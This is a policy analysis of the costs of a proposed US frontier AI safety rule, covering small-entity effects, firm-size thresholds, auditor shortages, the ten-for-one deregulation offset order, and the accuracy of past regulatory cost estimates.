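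The rule would probably keep some small and new firms out. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier starts at $50 million of revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year, although Rep. Obernolte says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A company with annual revenue of $30 million and annual AI spending of $400 million would be a "large frontier developer" under the bill but a small business under Commerce's limits.

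Universities and non-profits are harder to classify. Commerce's proposal covered them because its definition of a company included academic institutions and research centres. The notice defines a small organisation as a non-profit that is independently owned and operated and "not dominant in its field", with no limit on revenue or staff. A private university with a $10 billion endowment could arguably qualify as small, as could a non-profit developer with $500 million in donations, unless its models led the field. A state university probably would not, since it is neither a private non-profit nor a small local government. Commerce's certification does not discuss any of these cases.

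Few universities could afford a training run above the main threshold of 10^26 operations. But President Biden's order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Commerce left to a separate survey. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and a run of 10^23 costs about $140,000. Many university laboratories could afford the smaller run, so Commerce's reasoning about vast computing power would not have applied to biological models.

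### Start-ups the analysis can ignore

Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models, and a court ruling about electricity prices lets an agency leave them out when it analyses a rule's effect on small firms. In 1983 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) allowed power companies to charge customers for part of the cost of plants still under construction. FERC expected wholesale prices to rise by an average of 3.57 per cent at first. Small towns and rural co-operatives that bought the power argued that FERC should have analysed the effect on them, but the court ruled that it did not have to.

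The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected their argument in *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985). Judge Robert Bork noted that the Act tells agencies to estimate the number of small entities "to which the proposed rule will apply", and the commission's rule applied to the power companies, not their customers. The customers cited a senator's statement that agencies should consider "direct and indirect effects", but Bork doubted that Congress would have given agencies such a large task without discussing it.

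The court applied the same reading in later cases, including one on air-quality standards in 1999. In 2007 it ruled for small aircraft-repair subcontractors because the Federal Aviation Administration's rule required drug tests for the subcontractors' employees.

Suppose a start-up with 20 employees spends $300,000 a year running an open-weight model. If a federal rule leads the developer to stop publishing weights, and the start-up has to pay $800,000 a year for a closed model instead, its costs rise by $500,000 a year. Under *Mid-Tex*, the agency could still certify that the rule does not significantly affect small entities.

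The agency should count that loss in the main regulatory impact analysis, which covers indirect effects. The earlier estimates of delay include what start-ups lose when a model is late, but they leave out the cost when developers decide not to publish weights. They also don't show how much of the total falls on small firms. The agency has no duty under the Regulatory Flexibility Act to look for alternatives that would spare those firms.

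The power companies' customers had more success with their argument about competition. The court sent part of the rule back because FERC had not properly considered whether power companies could use it to squeeze out customers that also competed with them. AI developers also compete with their customers, for example when they sell a coding assistant as well as the model that other companies' assistants use. But start-ups might find this argument harder to win, because FERC had a specific duty to consider competition.

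It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act regulates firms that fine-tune models. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the 10^26 operations include the original training run and later fine-tuning. A start-up that slightly modifies someone else's open-weight frontier model might therefore become a frontier developer, but the bill's definition of a developer could also be read as covering only firms that used that much computing power themselves. California's definition is clearer, according to the text on Counsel Stack, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". An early New York bill went further than either, and its New York State Senate text counted any model distilled from a frontier model (trained to reproduce what the larger model knows) as a frontier model too. If an agency read the FRONTIER Act broadly, it would have to count start-ups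 that fine-tune frontier models among the small entities it regulates.

The outside assessors could also be small entities, since many AI evaluation groups are small companies or non-profits. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to license the bodies that assess very large developers, and would hold their subcontractors to the same duties. Even if no developer were small, the agency might need a full analysis of how the licensing rule affects assessors.

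### A fixed cost at three sizes

Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Setting up the channel costs a firm of 200 people nearly as much as it costs a firm of 2,000. A fixed cost of $19 million a year would take 38 per cent of revenue at a firm with $50 million in annual revenue, 3.8 per cent at one with $500 million and 0.38 per cent at one with $5 billion.

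Thresholds change these shares. The table applies the reference rule's high-case prices to three hypothetical companies that spend $400 million, $800 million and $5 billion a year on AI. The columns differ only in which companies have the full duties. A company with only the basic duties pays about $6 million a year for a model report, incident monitoring and legal review.

| Yearly revenue | FRONTIER Act thresholds | Illinois threshold | Threshold in Anthropic's framework |
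|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $19m (38%) | $6m (12%) | $0 |
| $500m | $19m (3.8%) | $6m (1.2%) | $0 |
| $5bn | $76m (1.5%) | $76m (1.5%) | $76m (1.5%) |

The middle company narrowly avoids Illinois's full duties, which start above $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's framework would completely exempt the two smaller companies, because they are below both its revenue and research thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are the hardest on the smallest company.

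The table also understates the advantage of being large. In the low case, the very large developers already do most of what the rule requires, so each would pay about $0.4 million a year. A smaller developer would pay $3 million, more than seven times as much, even before adjusting for size.

### Staying below the line

AI companies may try to stay just below a threshold, as French firms do near 50 employees. Economists call this *bunching*. In the table, crossing the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue adds $13 million a year in costs. A company that keeps 20 per cent of each extra dollar of sales as profit would need another $65 million of revenue to cover that, so it would earn more at $499 million than at $550 million. But a start-up that doubles its revenue every year would get from $500 million to $565 million in about two months, so bunching is a bigger problem for companies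 that have nearly stopped growing.

Companies can't easily avoid the thresholds in other ways. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, so splitting a company in two would not help. Moving out of Illinois would not help either, because the state's law covers any developer whose models people there can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

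The FRONTIER Act could discourage safety work because spending on security and evaluation counts towards its $1 billion threshold. If a company has spent $995 million over three years and has enough revenue to qualify, another $5 million of safety testing would move it into the middle tier. Excluding safety spending from the total would fix this.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that governments be able to change both the numbers and the measure used. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them or switch to a different measure. That would protect small firms from stricter thresholds later, but the rule would not cover a dangerous model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

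### Do computing costs already keep small firms out?

A company that can't afford a frontier training run would not enter the market even without a rule. If the run costs $140 million, a year of compliance at $3 million to $19 million adds 2 to 14 per cent to that cost. A company trying to match the leaders also has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and much larger runs, so compliance would be a smaller share of its spending.

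This is a good reply for now, but it gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper. If the price of computation falls by 30 per cent a year, the $140 million run will cost about $24 million in five years. Compliance in the high case would then add about 80 per cent to that cost. The agency could prevent this by raising the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would require officials to consider doing so at least every two years.

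The reply also doesn't apply to a company that has already paid for its computing power and is deciding whether to grow. That company has to weigh what the next customer or model would bring in against the cost of the added duties.

If the rule kept out a serious rival, the loss could be much larger than the cost of compliance. Suppose customers would have spent $50 billion a year on AI, and without the rival they pay 5 per cent more and use 5 per cent less. The higher price mostly transfers money from customers to the remaining developers. The lost use was worth about $2.5 billion to customers and would have cost $1 billion to provide, so society loses about $1.5 billion a year. If the rule had a 5 per cent chance of keeping out such a rival, the expected cost would be $75 million a year. Nobody has good evidence for that probability, so the agency should show the result separately from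 its compliance estimate.

### Waiting for an assessor

A shortage of assessors could hurt smaller firms even if the rule exempted them from the most expensive duties. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The FRONTIER Act sets similar conditions. Many people with that expertise work for developers or own shares in them.

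Queues grow quickly as assessors approach full capacity. For one team that receives requests at random, a standard formula gives the average wait:

average wait = length of an assessment × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

If assessments last a month on average and the assessment team is busy half the time, a developer waits one month. If the team is busy 80 per cent of the time, the wait is four months, and at 90 per cent it is nine months. Booking assessments in advance would shorten these waits.

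Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer stuck waiting for an auditor could still release a model, but it could be fined. A company that newly qualifies for the middle tier would have 90 days to hire an auditor and could owe up to $1 million for each day it was late. At that maximum, being 50 days late would cost a company with $50 million in yearly revenue a full year's sales. Companies already in the tier when the bill passed would all need an auditor by the same date, one year after passage, so the auditor shortage could be worst at the start.

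Very large developers could also outbid smaller ones for the same experts. If this competition doubled a smaller developer's audit fee from $2 million to $4 million, the extra $2 million would mostly be a transfer to the auditor, but it would still make entry harder.

The bill has some protections. Very large developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after Commerce first licensed one that had room for a client. Assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which should make it easier to start an assessment firm. The Government Accountability Office would report on the assessor market every year. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, calls that review "useful and late", because assessors have to be ready before the duties begin. The newsletter proposes that Congress require published waiting times and decide whether developers may take valid evidence from one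 assessor to another. Both ideas would cost little, though the second would need strict rules for handling secrets.

### Do large developers want the rule?

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, the first time it had backed such a federal mandate (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading companies shape rules to suit themselves. Amuse on X argues that established firms favour constraints "they can carry and rivals cannot", and cites a 2025 Cato Institute study that describes audits and impact assessments as natural places for capture.

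Large AI companies have an incentive to support the rule because, in the low case, it would cost OpenAI almost nothing while its smaller rivals would pay $3 million each. A rule can also help large companies even if they did not write it, as the GDPR did when it briefly increased concentration among websites' suppliers.

OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the bill would keep rivals out. OpenAI would fall into the top tier, which carries the most demanding duties. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said that a federal framework should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. A company trying to burden start-ups would more likely ask for low thresholds. Large companies also don't all agree. The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June drew opposition from industry groups as well as from labour and civil society, according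 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

An agency could test the charge by comparing what large developers ask for in their comments. Higher thresholds and more licensed assessors would help new firms. A request that every developer copy the leaders' internal procedures would deserve more suspicion, because the leaders have already paid for those procedures. The agency could instead specify what a test must establish and let each developer choose the cheapest reliable method.

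## Would other rules have to be repealed to make room for this one?

Other rules would probably have to be repealed, though the requirement might be only a formality. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14192, an agency must repeal ten existing rules for each significant new one and offset the new rule's cost. If only compliance spending counts as a cost, the reference rule would need offsetting savings with a present value of $0.6 billion to $8.9 billion. If the cost of delayed model releases counts too, a one-month delay raises the upper figure to about $63 billion. The White House could also exempt the rule or let it use another agency's savings, so whether the White House supported the rule would matter more than the size of the required offset.

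### Ten out, one in

The order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two limits. An agency that proposes a regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from those repeals must cover the new rule's cost. From fiscal year 2026, OMB's director also gives each agency a yearly cap on total added cost, which can be negative. An agency can exceed its cap only if a law requires the rule or the director approves it in writing.

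*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), written by the then acting head of OIRA, requires offsets only for significant rules and guidance. Any final action that reduces costs can serve as an offset, including one that shortens a form. The reference rule would probably count as significant even in the low case of $41 million a year, because OIRA can label a rule significant if it raises novel legal or policy issues.

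Agencies discount costs and savings at 7 per cent and state them in 2024 dollars. According to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, they also assume that both last for ever, unless they have a specific and credible reason to use another period. That makes the formula short:

present value = yearly cost ÷ 0.07

A cost of $200 million every year has a present value of about $2.9 billion. A one-off saving of $200 million is equivalent to only $14 million a year, so an agency can't offset the cost of a permanent rule by postponing another rule's paperwork for a year.

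Agencies can bank surplus repeals and savings, which never expire. Banked savings can offset larger costs that start later, because OIRA discounts each cost from the year it starts. A saving of $100 million a year that began in 2025 can cover a cost of $122.5 million a year that begins in 2028. Commerce could use repeals by any of its own offices to offset an AI rule, but would need the OMB director's approval to use another department's.

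The FRONTIER Act would order Commerce to issue rules within 180 days. Because that deadline would be statutory, Commerce could publish the rules before finding any offsets. It would still have to find the offsets "as soon as practicable", and any provisions that Congress had left to Commerce's discretion might not get the extra time. Clark also told agencies to measure the costs of such rules against a pre-statute baseline, so Commerce would have to offset the cost of duties that Congress itself had chosen.

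An agency that misses the targets only has to send OMB, within 30 days after the fiscal year ends, a plan for catching up, and nobody can sue to enforce the order. OIRA has more power before a rule comes out, when it can hold on to the draft.

### No published cap

OMB does not appear to have published any agency's cap for fiscal year 2026 or for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* said only that the 2026 caps would come "in the future". Correspondence from the NRC, the nuclear regulator, mentions a "proposed Cost Allowance" for 2026, which suggests that OMB settles the figures privately with each agency. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much room Commerce has under its cap.

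OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the latest full official tally, lists 646 deregulatory actions, 5 regulatory ones and $211.8 billion in savings for fiscal 2025. Commerce had nine deregulatory actions and savings of $0 million. More repeals should be easy to find, since American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) counts 64 deregulatory entries for the department. Savings could be harder to find, because Commerce's fisheries service writes many rules but routine catch limits don't earn credit.

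OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projected savings of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2026. By early July, the American Action Forum had counted about $1.1 trillion, nearly all of it from one action, the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of its "endangerment finding" on greenhouse gases and the vehicle standards that depended on it. Without that action, the savings were about $18 billion.

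Later claims are harder to reconcile. WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026) reports that the EPA alone says it has saved more than $1.6 trillion. Yet Bolden's *290 Orders In 21 Months* reports a White House estimate of $1.5 trillion for the whole government, "or about $17,500 a year for a family of four". Dividing $1.5 trillion by the US population gives about $17,500 for every four people in total, not per year. If the $1.5 trillion is a present value, as in OIRA's tally, the yearly saving for a family of four is about $1,200.

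The official tally may also greatly overstate what businesses save. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that the Treasury claimed $128.6 billion in savings without repealing any regulations. The Treasury's 118 actions mainly withdrew tax notices and rulings, many of which concerned provisions that Congress had repealed long ago. Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion, partly for rescinding a chemical security programme whose legal authority had expired in 2023. OIRA has not published the calculations behind each action, so outsiders cannot check them.

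If Commerce offset an AI rule's $620 million a year in engineers' time and security spending by withdrawing guidance that nobody follows, the official total cost of regulation would stay the same, but the actual burden on business would rise by the full $620 million.

### A good rule still needs offsets

The order's offset requirement ignores benefits. In the earlier break-even example, the reference rule costs $4.4 billion a year and leaves the country $3.6 billion better off, but Commerce needs the same offsets as it would for a rule that prevented no harm.

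The repeals can reduce or erase that gain. If the repealed rules also cost $4.4 billion a year but had benefits of $6 billion, the country loses $1.6 billion a year from the repeals and is still $2 billion better off overall. If they had benefits of $9 billion, it loses $4.6 billion and ends up $1 billion worse off. OMB would credit Commerce with the same saving in both cases.

Agencies must still weigh benefits under Executive Order 12866, for both the new rule and each repeal. Clark told them not to justify a repeal, even in part, by the need for an offset. An agency that followed this strictly would repeal only rules that deserved it anyway, and the country would lose nothing from the offsets. But officials who need $63 billion of savings have a reason to judge old rules harshly. The AI rule's notice also doesn't have to name the repeals that offset it, so readers might never connect them.

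### Does delay count as a cost?

The order's limits apply to "incremental cost", a broader term than compliance spending. A lawyer who wanted to count only compliance spending could still cite the opening section, where President Trump says he wants to reduce the "private expenditures required to comply with Federal regulations".

Clark told agencies to measure costs by the methods of Circular A-4, which include opportunity costs. He said that when a rule opens up new choices for consumers or producers, the saving includes the consumer and producer surplus (buyers' and sellers' gains) from the activity it allows, minus fixed costs. By the same logic, the cost of a rule that makes people wait for a model should include what they lose by waiting.

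Leaving delay out would also let agencies record net savings by issuing a rule and then repealing it. Commerce could issue the reference rule at a recorded cost of $0.6 billion a year, then repeal it and claim savings of $4.4 billion a year for ending both the compliance work and the delay. Clark partly closed this loophole by telling agencies not to claim more for repealing a recent rule than the cost they projected when they issued it, unless credible new evidence shows the projection was too low.

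So delay should count, but an agency has some freedom over the details. Where an effect could be classed as either a cost or a lost benefit, the agency should follow its past practice, but no agency has a past practice for frontier AI. The delayed drug in the earlier health example could be classed either way, and counting it as a cost would add about $0.85 billion to the offset. OIRA decides case by case how much weight to give costs without a dollar value, such as a smaller lead over China.

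The table uses the earlier estimates of compliance spending and the middle estimates of the cost of delay. It assumes that every cost continues forever and that developers repeat their upfront security spending every ten years.

| What counts as a cost | Yearly cost | Offset needed (present value) | Share of all savings in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance only, low case | $41m | $0.6bn | 0.3% |
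| Compliance only, high case | $620m | $8.9bn | 4% |
| High case plus a one-month delay | $4.4bn | $63bn | 30% |
| High case plus a three-month delay | $12.1bn | $173bn | 82% |

Counting a one-month delay makes the required offset seven times as large. Both figures are based on costs that last forever. If Commerce persuaded OIRA that an AI rule would be obsolete in ten years, each offset would fall by about half.

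Registration fees would need no offset, but the time officials spend running the register might. Commerce would reduce the cost it must offset far more by stating that tests will finish before launch than by any cut in reporting. OIRA should therefore ask for evidence of developers' testing schedules before it accepts an estimate of zero delay.

### Ways round the order

The order exempts rules issued for a national security purpose, and preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons sounds like one. But Clark limited the exemption to rules whose main direct benefit is better security and for which OIRA agrees there is "good cause" to skip the normal notice and comment. The FRONTIER Act would require notice and comment, so Commerce could hardly argue it had good cause to skip them.

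In practice, agencies seem to get more latitude. The American Action Forum found that Commerce had 93 exempt actions on its agenda, more than any other agency, and could not see why some of them qualified. It also marks a Homeland Security rule on reporting cyber incidents as eligible for an exemption, although the department had already published a proposal with an estimated cost of $1.3 billion. Incident reporting is one of the reference rule's main duties, so this precedent is encouraging for Commerce.

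The OMB director can also exempt any rule, and must do so if the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy requests it. OIRA may also exempt a rule that saves the government a lot of money. According to American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation*, the health department used this savings exemption for a rule that creates almost 18.6 million hours of paperwork a year. A frontier AI rule wouldn't save the government enough money to qualify, but a White House that wanted the rule could have either official request an exemption.

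Commerce would still need offsets if it issued significant guidance instead of a rule. An emergency order against one model might need them too, because the executive order covers agency statements of "particular applicability" and holding back a valuable model for three months could cost $250 million. But OIRA would probably exempt an emergency order on security grounds or let Commerce find the offsets later.

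The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 probably needs no offset, because it is a set of company promises rather than an agency's rule. It could also make a later rule easier to offset, because anything a company already spends on an outside audit because of the accord would be part of the baseline rather than a cost of the rule.

### Could replacing state laws count as deregulation?

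Only repeals of federal rules count toward the ten the order requires, so striking down state laws would not help meet that number. But a federal rule that replaced state laws might not need any repeals. Clark defined a deregulatory action as one with total costs below zero, and the baseline includes what companies spend to comply with state law, so a rule that saved more of that spending than it added in new costs could count as deregulatory.

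Clark's treatment of the opposite case gives this argument some support. When a federal agency waives pre-emption so that a state can apply its own rules, OIRA may treat the waiver as a regulatory action. If allowing state rules can add to regulatory costs, blocking them can presumably reduce those costs. But Clark did not address blocking state rules, and he left OIRA to judge transfers of authority to the states case by case.

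The reference rule would have a net cost even after counting the savings from replacing state filings. In the earlier example, a single set of federal filings saved each developer $200,000 a year, or $3 million across 15 developers. The low case adds $41 million a year in costs, which leaves a net cost of $38 million a year and an offset of more than $0.5 billion. Only a rule that did little more than merge the state filings would save money overall. OIRA can also separate the parts of a rule that save money from the parts that add costs, and require offsets for the parts that add costs. The argument that the rule saves money would be even weaker under Rep. Trahan's November outline, which keeps the stricter state laws.

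### What happened under two-for-one

President Trump's first version, in force from January 2017 to January 2021, required two repeals for each new rule. Officials claimed it saved a lot of money, though the White House (2025) says savings in fiscal 2025 were $211.8 billion, more than in all four years of the first term.

Independent evidence suggests that the two-for-one order changed how agencies counted rules at least as much as it changed the rules themselves. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that agencies counted repeals of any kind but only significant new rules, as they do now. According to the American Action Forum, 2018 was the only calendar year of that term in which agencies reported an overall fall in regulatory costs. So the order did not stop agencies from issuing expensive rules, although some of those rules may have been exempt.

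Agencies issued fewer big rules at first. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts 23 economically significant rules in 2017, compared with 54 in President Obama's first year and 70 in President Biden's. But a president who dislikes regulation would probably have issued fewer rules even without the order. In 2025, under the stricter ten-for-one order, agencies issued 43. That count includes large repeals, so it doesn't show that the newer order is weaker.

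Agencies still issue costly rules. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* describes a renewable fuel rule as the costliest regulatory action under the current order at that point. By early July, the 11 regulatory rules of fiscal 2026 had added $45.7 billion in costs, according to the American Action Forum. Compliance with the reference rule would cost less than a fifth of that in the high case, but a one-month delay would raise the rule's total cost above that of all 11 combined. The comparison is rough because the rules' costs may cover different periods.

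A later president can revoke the order, as President Biden revoked the first one on his first day in office. If Commerce issued an AI rule in 2028 and put off finding the offsets, the next president could cancel the requirement before Commerce had met it. Rules that agencies had already repealed would stay repealed unless those agencies or Congress reinstated them.

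## Are the costs really easier to count than the benefits?

Only some of the costs are easier to count. An agency could estimate the cost of the staff, testing and paperwork required by the reference rule much more reliably than the chance of an AI disaster. But if the rule delays every release by a month, about $3.8 billion of its $4.4 billion yearly cost is based on forecasts of what AI will do for the economy, which are nearly as speculative as forecasts of disaster.

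### Spending is easier to count than losses

There are good reasons to think the costs are easier to count. Developers start paying soon after a rule takes effect, the agency knows roughly who they are, and the time of engineers and auditors can be priced at market wages. The benefit is a lower chance of something that has never happened, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help, so there is no record from which to estimate how often it occurs.

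Economists have also made more progress on measuring compliance costs. Cato Institute (2024) describes a study that combined data on the tasks in each occupation with companies' spending on wages and found that the average US firm spends 1.3 to 3.3 per cent of its wage bill on complying with regulation. *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* (Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang, 2024) reviews methods of this kind and finds that most of the progress concerns companies' own compliance costs. The review groups costs to society with benefits. Both are much harder to estimate, mostly because an analyst has to work out what whole markets would have looked like without the rule.

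The cost to society of delaying a model is hard to count, partly because it depends on the same unknown as the benefit of delay. Nobody knows in advance whether a model's skill at designing proteins would speed up a cure or help someone build a weapon.

Part of the disagreement is about labels. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, suggests that agencies count the resources a rule uses up as costs, and changes in people's welfare as benefits. A delayed cure would then reduce the rule's benefits instead of adding to its costs, and costs would be easier to count almost by definition. OMB did not adopt this approach in its 2023 guidance. The label makes no difference to net benefits, but it matters a lot under President Trump's ten-for-one order, where only costs count.

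### The whole account

The table ranks every line of the reference rule's cost by the quality of its evidence, from best to worst. It assumes a one-month delay to every release. The order is a judgement, and someone else could reasonably swap neighbouring rows.

| Line | Yearly cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff | $10m to $50m | California's average cost per post, with a guess at the number of posts |
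| Frameworks, model reports and legal review | $6m to $40m | Known wages, plausible hours and one price list from 2023 |
| Staff for capability tests, and outside assessment | $11m to $145m | The same price list, but no published fee for a full audit |
| Incident monitoring | $3m to $54m | Known wages, assumed staffing |
| Computing for tests | $1m to $50m | No published prices |
| Weight security | $10m to $281m | No public estimate for any level of protection |
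| Productivity lost to delay | $0.6bn to $22bn | Growth forecasts that disagree widely, and a frontier share that nobody has measured |
| One delayed drug | $40m to $50m | An official value for each death prevented, but guesses about the discovery |
| Lost foreign profits | $0.3bn to $3bn | Assumed sales and an assumed shift to Chinese rivals |
| A serious rival kept out | $75m | A guess that the chance is 5 per cent |
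| Models that developers cancel or don't publish openly | No price | Loose comparisons with other industries |
| Security and influence lost with a month of lead over China | No price | Officials' judgement |

The first six rows make up the compliance cost of $41 million to $620 million. Replacing state filings might save about $3 million. The high compliance figure, the middle estimate of lost productivity ($3.8 billion) and the other priced rows total $4.8 billion to $7.5 billion a year, of which compliance is only 8 to 13 per cent.

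I would not put the combined total at the top of an analysis, because it adds wages an agency can check to guesses it can't check. But if developers finish their tests before the planned launch, the delay costs disappear and most of what remains is compliance. So the costs of a rule that causes no delay are easier to count than its benefits.

### How accurate were past cost forecasts?

Agencies often get even compliance costs wrong. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of what the rules cost. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

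However, for rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, estimates of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often about right. When they were wrong, they were too high about as often as too low. Total costs were lower than estimated largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies expected.

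OMB's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) covers 47 rules from 1975 to 1996 and checks forecasts of benefits as well as costs. It counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25 per cent of it. The last two rows of the table below leave out 13 pesticide rules.

| Forecast | Rules checked | Accurate | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 40 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Benefits | 39 | 18 | 19 | 2 |
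| Costs, without pesticide rules | 27 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Benefits, without pesticide rules | 26 | 6 | 18 | 2 |

Excluding pesticide bans, agencies were right about costs 37 per cent of the time and about benefits 23 per cent of the time, so costs were a little easier to forecast. Including the bans makes the benefit forecasts look more accurate than the cost forecasts, because OMB mostly measured benefits in physical units and a ban by definition removes the expected amount of pesticide. When benefit forecasts were wrong, they were nearly always too high, which is a caution for supporters of an AI rule.

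Agencies' published cost ranges don't reflect how often their estimates were wrong. For 88 major rules from 1994 to 2004, OMB put total costs at $34.8 billion to $39.4 billion a year and total benefits at $69.6 billion to $276.8 billion. The top of the cost range is 13 per cent above the bottom, while the top of the benefit range is about four times the bottom. Yet agencies' cost estimates were off by more than 25 per cent for 28 of the 40 rules in the table. A narrow range for an AI rule's compliance cost would be suspect for the same reason.

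Later reviews support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports on 34 comparisons across 24 rules and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute, agencies in that project overestimated benefits by at least 25 per cent in 10 of 22 cases, were fairly accurate in six and underestimated them in six.

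EPA has found it hard to check its own cost forecasts. In 2014 it published four case studies covering five rules (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*). Good data on what companies had spent were scarce. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on peer-reviewed studies of just 13 significant EPA rules.

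All of these samples are small, and researchers did not choose the rules at random. OMB calls its 47 rules a convenience sample, and they are less than a tenth of the major rules it reviewed. None of them is much like a rule on frontier AI. An agency could at least avoid EPA's problem by asking the 15 developers to record their spending on the rule from its first year.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

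Companies often found cheaper ways to comply. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives the example of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make the substitute HFC-134a, so EPA's analysts did not expect it to replace the CFC used in refrigeration. From 1991, most new American car air conditioners contained it. Agencies tend to miss such changes because they often have to show that companies can comply with existing technology.

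Agencies were especially likely to overestimate the cost of rules that gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose the method, such as tradable pollution permits. They overestimated the cost of seven of the eight such rules in the working paper. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) draws a similar lesson from EPA's reassessment of its mercury rule, that flexible rules generally cost less and work better when circumstances change unexpectedly. That is another reason to let developers choose their own test methods.

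Sometimes a rule was cheap because companies did not fully comply. This is the main reason steelmakers spent far less than OSHA expected on its 1976 coke oven rule. An AI rule could look cheap in the same way if developers ran shallow tests and nobody checked.

Agencies also misjudged what would have happened without their rules. In 2001, Congress overturned OSHA's ergonomics rule, which aimed to reduce strain injuries. Within three years, according to OMB, the improvement without the rule was over 50 per cent larger than OSHA had expected from ten years with it. An agency regulating AI could make the same mistake by underestimating how much safety work developers would do voluntarily.

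The rulemaking process pushes cost estimates up. Agencies often soften a rule late in the process without updating its estimated cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a review of 12 rules, all of which had changed in ways that saved money. Companies also supply much of the data, and they have more reason to challenge an estimate that is too low than one that is too high.

### When the bill was higher than expected

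The largest underestimate in these reviews was for EPA's requirement that fuel companies blend in biofuels or buy credits from others who had. Morgenstern reports that credit prices in 2013 and 2014 exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400 per cent. Credit prices are an upper limit on the cost, and speculators may have pushed them up, but average prices were also well above the forecast. EPA had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels.

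This case worries me most, because some of the tests an AI rule might require are not ready either. If the rule required a reliable test for a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure, developers could spend heavily and still fail to comply. Legal Planet notes that many regulatory schemes have provisions that relax requirements when costs are unexpectedly high. An AI rule could, for example, suspend a testing duty when no qualified assessor is available.

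Other underestimates were smaller. The extra brake light in cars' rear windows cost twice as much as the government predicted and had an eighth of the predicted benefit, though OMB still considers it very cost-effective. Prices can also leave out part of the cost. Energy standards made five kinds of appliance more efficient, and prices were lower than officials expected, but many front-loading washing machines from those years grew mould, and the owners won a settlement.

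None of this evidence helps much in estimating the largest rows in the reference rule's account. The costs that Harrington and colleagues say agencies usually count include equipment and running costs but not discouraged investment or slower innovation, and their comparisons cover only direct costs. A supporter of the rule can fairly use these comparisons to argue that $620 million is too high for compliance, but not to reduce the $3.8 billion for delay.

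### What happens to effects without a price?

The 2003 Circular A-4 tells agencies to put a dollar value on an effect if they can. If they can't, they should give a quantity, such as the number of people affected, or failing that a description. They should also say which unpriced effects matter most and why, and do a break-even analysis if those effects could change the decision. These instructions cover unpriced costs as well as unpriced benefits, so they apply to losing some of the lead over China as much as to preventing a catastrophe.

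Critics say readers look at the totals and forget the descriptions. Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, argued in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) that most such analyses are "complete cost-incomplete benefit" studies. Companies' costs have market prices, but many of the benefits do not, so those benefits end up counting as zero. Ackerman and Heinzerling also objected to pricing lives at all, and to discounting, which makes deaths in the distant future look trivial.

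Their description fits a pollution rule better than an AI rule, because the count of an AI rule's costs would be incomplete too. An agency that put a dollar value on compliance and delay but described the catastrophe only in words would be doing what they criticise. If it put a dollar value on compliance alone and described delay and the catastrophe in words, the total would leave out large effects on both sides, and nobody could say in advance which side that favoured.

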